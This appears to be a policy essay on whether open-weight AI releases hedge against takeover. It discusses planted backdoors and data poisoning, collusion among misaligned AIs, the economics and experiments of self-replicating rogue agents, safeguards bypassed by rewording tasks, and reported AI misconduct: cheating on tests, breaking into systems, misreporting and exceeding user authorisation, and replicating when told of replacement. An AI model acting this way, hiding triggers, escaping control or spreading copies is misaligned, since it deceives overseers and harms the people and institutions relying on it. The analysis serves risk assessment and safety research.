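The worst flaw that copies could share is one planted on purpose. A developer could train a model to work normally except in certain circumstances, when it would favour the developer's interests. Suppose a company publishes such a model, and police forces, ministries and rival firms adopt it because it is free and excellent. If the company's leaders then attempted a coup, these copies could overlook intrusions, give subtly bad advice, or write software fixes that leave a way in. The release would have given the company influence inside the institutions that were supposed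 to restrain it.

The developer would not need any connection to the copies. The trigger could be a phrase in a news story that every defender's model reads that day, or the model could recognise what was happening. Unlike ordinary flaws, which appear at random moments, this one would appear exactly when the defenders most needed the model.

Experiments show that planting a simple hidden behaviour is easy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise, but 100 documents were too few. Larger training sets did not dilute the documents enough to stop the attack,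 even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Training a model to be loyal is much harder than training it to produce gibberish, because a loyal model would have to recognise the right situations and act subtly in them. Kimi K3 also has about 215 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. But a developer that wanted a loyal model would control all the training and could use as many examples as it liked. The figure of 250 matters more for outsiders, who might put poisoned pages on the public web. If several developers collected the same pages,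 their models could acquire the same trigger without any of the developers knowing.

Using models from different makers protects better against hidden loyalties than against ordinary mistakes, since each maker would plant a loyalty to itself. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of secretly serving its maker. If five organisations all use the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all five fail when its maker attempts a coup. If they use five models from unconnected makers, a coup by one maker disables at most one of the models. But the chance that at least one of the five is disloyal rises to about 41 per cent, so no single model should have access to everything.

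When the leading developer releases its best model, open models briefly catch up with the leader. But that model is also the one most likely to fail as a check on the leader, so a slightly weaker model from a rival may offer better protection.

### What outsiders can find in public weights

Public weights give investigators several advantages over a closed service. They can run the model as often as they like without the maker knowing what they are testing, look at its internal calculations, and retrain it to see what changes. They also know they are examining the same file everyone else has, whereas the owner of a closed service could give investigators one version and a targeted customer another.

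According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. Thoroughly examining a few dozen original models would therefore cover a large share of what people use, although someone could still add a hidden behaviour to an adapted version.

Investigators are very unlikely to find a trigger by trial and error. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion different phrases, and trying a million of them every second would take about four years. If the trigger is a situation, such as a disputed election, there is no list of phrases to try. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss triggered behaviour because the model acts normally whenever the trigger is absent. Investigators would have to look for signs of it in the model's internal workings, and finding none would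 not prove that the model has no trigger.

They would have a better chance if they had access to the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private. Even with access, the 250 documents in the largest experiment made up only about one word in every 600,000 of the text.

Defenders could try to remove a hidden behaviour without finding it, by training the model further on clean text. When Souly and colleagues did this with some of their models, the behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot check whether the retraining has worked.

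### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate against people

Models with separate origins might still collude against people. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that if several superintelligent AIs are misaligned and none is on people's side, they will probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Bostrom had a similar worry, and compared people in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with stronger states.

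Tom Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other when they could side with a group of people. Only one of them would need to accept an offer from people and inform on the rest. People can also make promises through courts and contracts, and they have reasons to uphold them. AIs planning to break the law and deceive everyone would find it harder to trust one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. The offer might not have to be large, because an AI that gains less and less from each extra unit of resources might accept a modest but safe reward.

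Thane Ruthenis, replying to another commenter who had proposed such a deal, thought that people could not take part in a genuine one. They could not enforce the deal against a superintelligence or check that the AI meant to comply, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. In his view, asking the AI for tools to verify its promises would not help, because it would design the tools to exploit errors in people's proof-checking software or reasoning.

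Finnveden supports offering deals but does not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a sufficient offer, even if one would work. The AIs would not have to rely on each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. If the AIs were capable enough, people might also be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson granted that very capable AIs would eventually become good at making deals while people might not, but he thought an informer could sometimes offer simple proof, such as evidence that another AI had tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

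Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AIs are. Ruthenis imagines a system that can defeat any check people devise, and a deal looks worthless against such a system. Davidson's proposal is much more promising if AIs are only somewhat more capable than people, because investigators could then confirm an informer's evidence for themselves. People would have to set up the offers before AIs reach that level, with a legal way to pay an AI and someone with the authority to promise payment.

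If each of five unrelated AIs has a 20 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But five copies of one model share an origin and may all make the same choice in the same situation. The chance that at least one informs would then stay near 20 per cent, however many copies there were.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a little evidence about whether copies would check one another, since nearly all the cooperating agents were copies of one model. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the others, so we can learn little from the case about how AIs would respond to a real offer. Developers could test that by placing agents in similar situations, some with a trusted way to report misconduct and some without, and comparing groups of identical copies with mixed groups.

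## Estimate how many uncontrolled agents a release adds

Anyone who downloads an open model can start an AI agent with it, then lose control of the agent or deliberately let it run uncontrolled. Such agents add danger, and a release is worthwhile as a hedge only if it removes more danger than it adds. The number of uncontrolled agents depends partly on how many people start one, but mostly on whether an agent can copy itself faster than others can shut the copies down.

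### Why open weights make this easier

If an escaped agent runs on a closed model, the developer can stop it by cutting off its access. To survive on its own, the agent would have to steal the weights, whereas an agent that runs on an open model can download them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could break into a computer and install a working AI model there. In some successful runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from its own machine.

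People who run a model on their own computers can also get round its safeguards, as CAISI (2026) noted when it assessed GLM-5.2. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that fine-tuning can do this with little money or effort. It adds that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Until developers can build weights that resist such changes, anyone estimating the danger should assume that some copies will have no safeguards.

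Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that nobody can monitor what people do with copies of released weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. A developer that publishes weights can only set licence terms, which are hard to enforce. Meta's terms ruled out military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

No one can recall released weights, either. A closed developer that discovers its model behaves dangerously can replace it for every user at once. An open developer can publish a safer version, but this doesn't remove the old one from computers that already have it. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

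### How a stray agent could keep itself going

METR described this danger in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". It has five steps.

1. The agent obtains a model's weights.
2. It pays for computers to run them on, or breaks into some.
3. It earns money, honestly or through crime.
4. It spends what is left over on setting up copies of itself.
5. It avoids shutdown, for example by hiding or by spreading its copies across many places.

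The agent could do all this on a person's instructions, without any such goal of its own. A criminal could tell it to spread, much as criminals already release self-spreading malware, and a reckless experimenter could do the same out of curiosity. The developer of a closed model has some chance of noticing such an instruction, but if the model is open, the first person to notice may be a victim.

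Paying for computers is one of the harder steps for an uncontrolled agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an analysis of whether agents could support themselves, suggests that they would have to rely on companies that accept cryptocurrency, since an agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. A human accomplice could open the accounts, so identity checks work better against an agent that has escaped than against one that somebody is helping.

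### When the copies multiply and when they die out

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that copies itself whenever its savings exceed a "replication budget", meaning the cost of setting up another copy. Suppose that each copy earns *w* dollars a day and spends *c* dollars a day on computing, that setting up a further copy costs *F* dollars, and that a copy runs for *T* days before it fails or somebody shuts it down. On average, each copy then sets up

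*R* = (*w* − *c*) × *T* ÷ *F*

further copies. If *R* is above 1, the population grows. If it is below 1, the population dies out, just as a disease does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting one Nvidia A100 chip, which can run the small open model Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, running a copy costs $36 a day. The other numbers here are invented. A copy that earns $50 a day has $14 left after rent. If it lasts 20 days and setting up another copy costs $200, *R* is 14 × 20 ÷ 200, or 1.4. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such copies after ten generations when earnings or survival change.

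| Earnings per day | Days before shutdown | *R* | Copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20 | 1.4 | About 29,000 |
| $50 | 10 | 0.7 | About 28 |
| $43 | 20 | 0.7 | About 28 |
| $60 | 10 | 1.2 | About 6,200 |

Small changes in earnings have a large effect on the spread because the copies spend most of their income on rent. A 14 per cent cut in earnings does as much to stop the spread as finding the copies twice as fast. Growth would also slow by itself as more copies competed for the same work or victims.

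An agent running on a larger model has to earn more to pay for its server. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $1,400 a day, nearly 40 times as much as the single A100, although several agents could share it. The open model most likely to spread may therefore be the smallest one that can earn enough to cover its server, and the best open model may be too expensive to run. An assessment of a release should cover the smaller models that people will make from it as well as the original.

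Below the threshold, each agent that somebody starts leads on average to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) copies, counting itself. That is about 3.3 copies if *R* is 0.7 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If 1,000 people each started one agent, there would be about 3,300 copies over time in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Above the threshold, a single agent's line may still die out by chance. If the number of further copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.4, the line has about a 49 per cent chance of ending. The chance that ten separate lines all end is only about 1 in 1,300. Thousands of people can try with public weights, whereas a thief who steals a closed model might make only a few attempts, so if a published model can sustain itself at all, somebody's copies will almost certainly spread.

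*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that *R* could rise over time, because copies that hide better or earn more would replace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Exact copies with the same weights and instructions would not differ, but agents could introduce differences by rewriting their instructions or fine-tuning their successors.

### How close current models are

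RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at least an even chance of succeeding once or more in ten attempts. But RepliBench tested each skill separately, and an agent that is good at every step may still fail to combine them. In another 2025 experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the computer it was copying itself to.

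Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade, tested whether agents could break into a server, copy a model's weights to it and get the copy to answer questions. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open Qwen model instead. The success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model that carried out the attack | Weights | Success rate |
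|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 19 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33 per cent |

The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three further machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

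The researchers had made the servers easy to attack, with one simple flaw each and no defences. They told the agents which server to attack but left them to find the flaw. Each server also had chips powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would be the main bottleneck in practice.

An agent that breaks into computers doesn't pay for servers, so its *R* is the number of suitable servers it finds before somebody removes it, multiplied by its success rate. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to find more than three such servers for the population to grow. At 6 per cent, it would have to find about 17. It might have plenty of time to do so, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry report that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder.

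None of these experiments ran the whole cycle, in which an agent supports itself and multiplies while people try to remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that researchers had seen AI systems persist in this way only in certain laboratory settings. The Palisade experiment three months later also used machines that its researchers had set up. These findings are good reason to think that *R* was well below 1 for the open models of early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about later models, because Claude Opus improved so much in three months.

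Agents have also shown little tendency to spread unprompted. Air and colleagues report that success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but that no agent tried to replicate without being asked. In other experiments, models did try when researchers put them under pressure or told them they would be replaced. A low tendency to spread protects people less when a model is open than when it is closed, because any user can ask an open model to spread. The larger Qwen model refused 62 per cent of the first set of tasks, but a user could often get around its refusals by describing the task differently.

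### What safety tests of open models have found

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and the American CAISI gives a good idea of what a stray copy of a strong open model could do in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In another test, using flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models gained it in 20 on average.

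The assessors concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies if somebody first got it into the network and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results may overstate what the model could do to a company that monitors its network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The closed models in the comparison also attempted the attacks, but only because the assessors had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face.

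GLM-5.3 looks more capable, although its results vary a lot between tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos model. The security company Irregular asked it to carry out 13 longer attacks, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's result is probably the better guide, because an agent trying to survive on its own would face a long series of tasks that depend on one another. That result suggests a large gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra.

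GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but Irregular's finding also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke explicit rules. In a set of tests, the company told the model not to write out code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This is a small offence, but it matters for uncontrolled agents because a model may ignore sensible limits set by its owner. Closed models cheat on tests too, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face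 did, but the developer of a closed model can at least search its records for such behaviour and retrain the model everyone uses.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, raise a related worry. While reading ordinary test transcripts, they noticed that the model sometimes considered how its actions might affect its own later training, although nothing in the tests had mentioned training. It reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers' best guess is that the model developed this habit while trying to work out, during training, what would earn a reward.

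In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them by behaving well during training. The transcripts do not show that GLM-5.3 has done this. But if a model that reasons this way did have hidden goals, tests before release might miss them, and the developer could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded.

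### What closed models already do

Closed models have produced uncontrolled agents too. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies describing deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents using Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control.

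These counts cannot show which kind of model is more likely to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic run enormous numbers of agents, keep records of what they do and have published some of the failures. Nobody has comparable records for open models, so an agent that escaped from a careless user might never be counted. The contrast may also be weaker than the Reuters finding suggests. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that independent security researchers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had described agents getting out of test environments. The researchers' example seems to have involved Kimi K3.

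Judging a release requires knowing how much danger it adds to what would exist anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk and compares open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. A model might help a criminal a great deal and still add little risk if the same help was already available.

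*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that researchers often estimate a model's contribution by giving it to one group of people and comparing them with a group without it. One such study compared how novices with access to several leading models and novices with only internet search performed on biology tasks. This measures what AI adds to a search engine. To measure what a new release adds, the second group would need access to closed services and the open models that people already have.

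The same reasoning applies to stray agents. Suppose 800 people would each start one uncontrolled agent with existing open models, for which *R* is 0.7. Those agents would lead to about 2,700 copies in total. If a better model raises *R* to 0.9 and leads another 200 people to start one agent each, the total rises to 10,000, so the release adds about 7,300. Nearly three-quarters of that increase comes from people who would have started an agent anyway but now have a better model. These numbers are also invented, but the example shows why counting only the people who gain access can badly understate the effect of a release.

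If the new model pushes *R* above 1, the number of copies will grow until they run out of money or machines, or until people get better at removing them. The first model to do this will therefore add far more risk than the ones before it. Later releases may add less, because people can already start agents that spread.

Open weights can also make an escape by a closed model worse. In the Palisade experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at breaking into a server and leaving an open model running there. If a closed agent did this in the real world, its developer could cut it off within minutes, but the open copies would keep running. They would be less capable than the closed agent but could follow the same instructions. Treating closed and open models as separate sources of uncontrolled agents would leave out this risk.

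### Whether the lag makes stray copies harmless

Scott Alexander is not very worried about takeover by open models. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that closed models will stay about six months ahead, so if they are on people's side, they can use that time to warn of a dangerous open model and help people prepare for it. He expects defenders to keep an advantage afterwards. There is some evidence that defenders can make use of such a lead. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But that lead was short, and many users are slow to install fixes.

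Alexander's argument assumes that the closed models are trustworthy, and he says that nobody currently knows how to ensure this. If the leading AI is misaligned, it may not warn anyone about the danger from open models, or it may use the six months for its own purposes. His reassurance therefore fails in one of the cases the hedge is meant to cover.

He also expects smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act, perhaps by banning open weights. This seems likely for ordinary computer crime. Self-spreading agents might give less warning, because a single release can turn a population that always dies out into one that keeps growing. A ban would then stop developers from publishing the next model, but people would still have to find and remove the copies already running.

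The lag limits the danger from stray copies. If open models are too weak to check the leader, stray copies of them are also too weak to beat the leader or the defenders it is helping. People who dismiss open models as a defence because they are six months behind should therefore not treat stray copies as if they were as capable as frontier models. Supporters of release, for their part, cannot consistently claim that the same models are strong enough to stop a takeover but too weak to do serious harm.

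Kokotajlo expected far stronger systems to find and stop anyone who used an old open model to build a weapon. That is reasonable if those systems watch over everyone and their owners let them act, but a small country or company outside their protection would benefit little.

The symmetry fails because defenders need models that can compete with the world's strongest system to stop a takeover, while a stray agent can do harm by attacking the weakest target it can find. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack one time in ten. An agent with those odds against each of 20 similar networks would have an 88 per cent chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. An old open model quickly loses its value as a check as the leader pulls further ahead, but it remains dangerous to a clinic for as long as the clinic's software is out of date.

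A stronger system could also recruit the stray copies. A misaligned AI in a closely watched data centre might be able to reach the internet but not move its own weights. Agents already running elsewhere, with their own money and computers, could carry out tasks for it that its developer would never see. The AI might persuade them, pay them, or break into their machines and change their instructions. The July attack is weak evidence about whether unrelated agents would cooperate in this way, because nearly all the agents in it were copies of one model.

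Recruits of this kind would add little computing power. Ten thousand copies running on one chip each would use less than 2 per cent as many chips as the largest data centre could hold, and most of their chips would be older. They would be useful to the leading AI because its developer could not switch them off. The leading AI hardly needs weaker agents if it can already copy its own weights to outside computers, but if its developer has contained it well, stray copies could undo much of that containment.

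Researchers could test the risk before such a population exists. They could place a strong model in a sealed network with weaker open models that have their own tasks and budgets. They would then give the strong model a goal it cannot reach alone and measure how often it gets the others to work for it. They would need to repeat the test with copies of the open models that have lost their safeguards, since those are most likely to be running without an owner.

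## Work out what a release does to the option of pausing

A release can add danger even if nobody misuses the model, because it may leave the leading developer unable to pause to make its own system safe. Bostrom gave this objection more weight than any benefit from having many competing AIs. The objection is awkward for supporters of the hedge because the hedge works best when others are close behind the leader, while a pause works best when they are far behind.

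### How a tight race removes the option

When developers share algorithms and code, more of them end up near the frontier. Bostrom supposes that the leader can invent or install some necessary part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the system is finished. The leader then has to hold its AI at that level while it designs, builds and tests the controls, which takes six months in his example.

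Suppose the leader needs a six-month pause to build controls for its system. If the nearest rival is eight months behind and keeps going, the leader finishes with a two-month lead. If the rival is only two months behind, it catches up two months into the pause and has four more months to pull ahead with a system that may lack such controls. A leader that expects this has to choose between launching an unsafe system and giving up its lead.

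A developer may also need a lead in order to use a system that is safer but slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The computing power of the largest data centre has been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes almost four years. A smaller handicap requires a shorter lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a real one, which growth at the same rate would make up for in just under two months. The leader might need to accept a handicap only until somebody finds a better method of control or it gets others to agree not to launch less safe systems.

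The number of competitors matters as well as their distance. If each developer near the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards (an invented figure), the chance that at least one will is 27 per cent with three developers, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on a joint pause.

The points above concern takeover by a misaligned AI. A pause for control work would not stop a small group that already has an obedient system from using it to seize power, and in that case the danger comes from a long lead. The same release could therefore make a coup harder and an AI takeover more likely.

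### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex essay tells the same story with two characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good an advantage. If Dr. Good publishes the work before testing is complete, that advantage disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans, put them into a supercomputer and switch it on.

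The story assumes that plans are enough to build the system, which Alexander no longer believes. Published weights would be more useful to Dr. Amoral than plans, because they are a finished system, but Dr. Amoral would get only the system Dr. Good already had.

How much a release helps Dr. Amoral therefore depends on when Dr. Good publishes. If the published model still needs control work, anyone with a suitable server can run it without controls that day, and Dr. Good loses the lead. If Dr. Good has made the published model safe in a way that later training cannot undo, and keeps its successor private, Dr. Amoral gets only a better starting point. The release would mainly benefit companies that own large data centres and had fallen behind. Few such companies exist, so publishing weights probably adds fewer serious competitors than Bostrom's argument about source code suggests.

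A good free model also puts commercial pressure on a developer that stops releasing new models, because its customers can switch to the free one. In July's industry letter, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the signatories complain that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition". From Bostrom's point of view, the competition they want is part of the problem.

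A pause might also slow the followers, many of which learn from the leader's models through distillation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If he is right, followers would find progress harder as they approached a leader that had paused, and a rival two months behind might need much longer than two months to catch up. Amodei's company competes with these developers, and nobody has seen what they would do if the leader paused.

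### Whether the leader would use its lead for safety

Bostrom's objection matters only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. If the leader would use all the extra time to get further ahead, a release that closed the gap would take nothing of value from the world.

Suppose a takeover has a 10 per cent chance if the leader does not pause and a 5 per cent chance if it does. If a leader with enough time has an even chance of pausing, taking that time away adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. That would cancel the 2.4 points that a release removed in the first worked example, where each of the four premises had a 70 per cent chance of holding. If the leader has only a 10 per cent chance of pausing, taking the time away adds half a point. These numbers are also invented, but anyone who makes this objection needs to estimate how likely the leader is to pause.

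Developers might also race less if they expected to do well after losing. Bostrom grants this, and it is easy to see in a small example. A careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of winning. One that rushes has a 60 per cent chance, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that its haste causes a disaster in which it gets nothing. If the winner receives 100 and the loser receives *s*, care is worth 40 + 0.6*s*, and rushing is worth

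0.9 × (60 + 0.4*s*) = 54 + 0.36*s*.

Rushing pays better as long as *s* is below about 58. Above that, even a selfish developer does better by being careful.

Publishing weights is a weak way to share the gains. A developer that loses the race but can download an older model receives far less than 58 per cent of the prize. Bostrom suggests cross-holdings of shares, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration, which would share the gains without bringing rivals closer to the frontier.

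Bostrom considers a project that starts open and closes when AI becomes dangerous, a plan OpenAI's founders were privately discussing by January 2016. This would keep the option of pausing, but rivals could not rely on a promise of openness that the developer meant to withdraw at the critical moment. The openness would also end just when it was supposed to protect people from a monopoly.

### Safety research that depends on open weights

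Outsiders with the weights may do safety work that the leader neglects. They can also work on making the model more capable, which could offset the benefit, but Bostrom suggests that safety gains more from outside help. Developers get regular, objective feedback on whether a system works, but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders also have less to gain from improving somebody else's product.

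In recent work on subliminal learning, for example, Feng and colleagues compared how readily hidden traits transfer under LoRA and under full training. This required control over exactly which weights changed, which customers of a closed service generally don't have.

It is less clear that Apollo Research needed open weights to discover that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions will affect its own training. The researchers noticed this by reading the model's reasoning, which closed services often show to outsiders only as a summary. But a closed developer could let outsiders read the full reasoning without publishing any weights.

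Much research of this sort uses small models, and publishing those does little to help rivals catch up with the leading developers. But results from small models may not hold for large ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes giving Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

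That is an argument for letting outsiders study frontier models, though not necessarily for releasing their weights. METR studied Anthropic's models without the weights becoming public, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. People who have the weights can publish what they find without the developer's consent.

Amodei rejects the industry letter's suggestion that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The examples above support the narrower claim that some questions are much easier to study with access to the weights.

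If agents can do safety research this quickly, a pause is also worth more than it used to be. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. They now think six extra months might decide the outcome, because agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much.

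### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence on whether a leading developer will stop. The company paused some model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August it halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards, and that Altman expected the delay to affect later releases.

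OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, a pause it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Lü (2026), also in Yicai, explains that the model had got worse in two respects. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised.

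So a developer at the frontier did give up time for safety, which counts against the view that nobody would. But the August and September pauses came to only about 25 days, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that came closest to the frontier in the autumn, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. OpenAI could stop for 25 days without open developers overtaking it. A six-month pause would have been a much harder test, because open models are about six months behind the frontier on many measures.

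The rival that mattered was Anthropic, a closed developer. Days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved its model. Liu reports that OpenAI's investors were already disappointed with its growth. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI later said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate.

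A developer can pause without losing its lead only until the nearest rival that keeps going catches up. Suppose a closed rival is one month behind the leader and the best open developer is four months behind. The leader can pause for one month. If a new release brings the open developer to within two months, the leader can still pause for one month, because the closed rival is still nearer. But if the closed rival agrees to pause too, the same release cuts the possible pause from four months to two. Open models at their present distance therefore mainly affect companies that want to pause together, rather than a company that pauses alone.

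This also reduces the earlier estimate of the harm. If there is only a one-in-five chance that an open release, rather than a closed rival, prevents the pause, the loss falls from 2.5 points to half a point. The loss would rise again if the closed developers reached an agreement.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Many people at these companies want such an agreement to be possible. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A count reproduced by Mowshowitz, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's had signed by the first evening.

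The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They think society may need more time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of frontier AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

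The statement does not mention open weights. OpenAI, which endorsed it, said it hoped to develop the tools with other labs and "the open-source community". OpenAI had also signed the industry letter supporting open weights. A company can consistently want both legal open models and a way to slow everyone down, but slowing everyone down requires the developers of the best open models to take part, and most of those developers are in China.

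A pause would be difficult to arrange under Anthropic's own conditions. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. An open developer two months behind would presumably count as near, so Anthropic would want the agreement of every developer that gets this close. Anthropic also points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Even an agreement among American companies might break antitrust law, as Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare.

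Only organisations with very large data centres can train a new frontier model, so inspectors enforcing a pause could concentrate on those. The millions of people who download open models would not all have to join the pause. That would change if better algorithms made frontier training much cheaper. Published models would stay in use throughout a pause, and people could keep fine-tuning them and using them for AI research.

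### Whether developers blame open-weight rivals

No developer appears to have publicly named open-weight rivals as its reason for not slowing down. Anthropic comes closest when it warns that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors catch up", but it does not identify them. In August it said it was not pausing because its safeguards were good enough.

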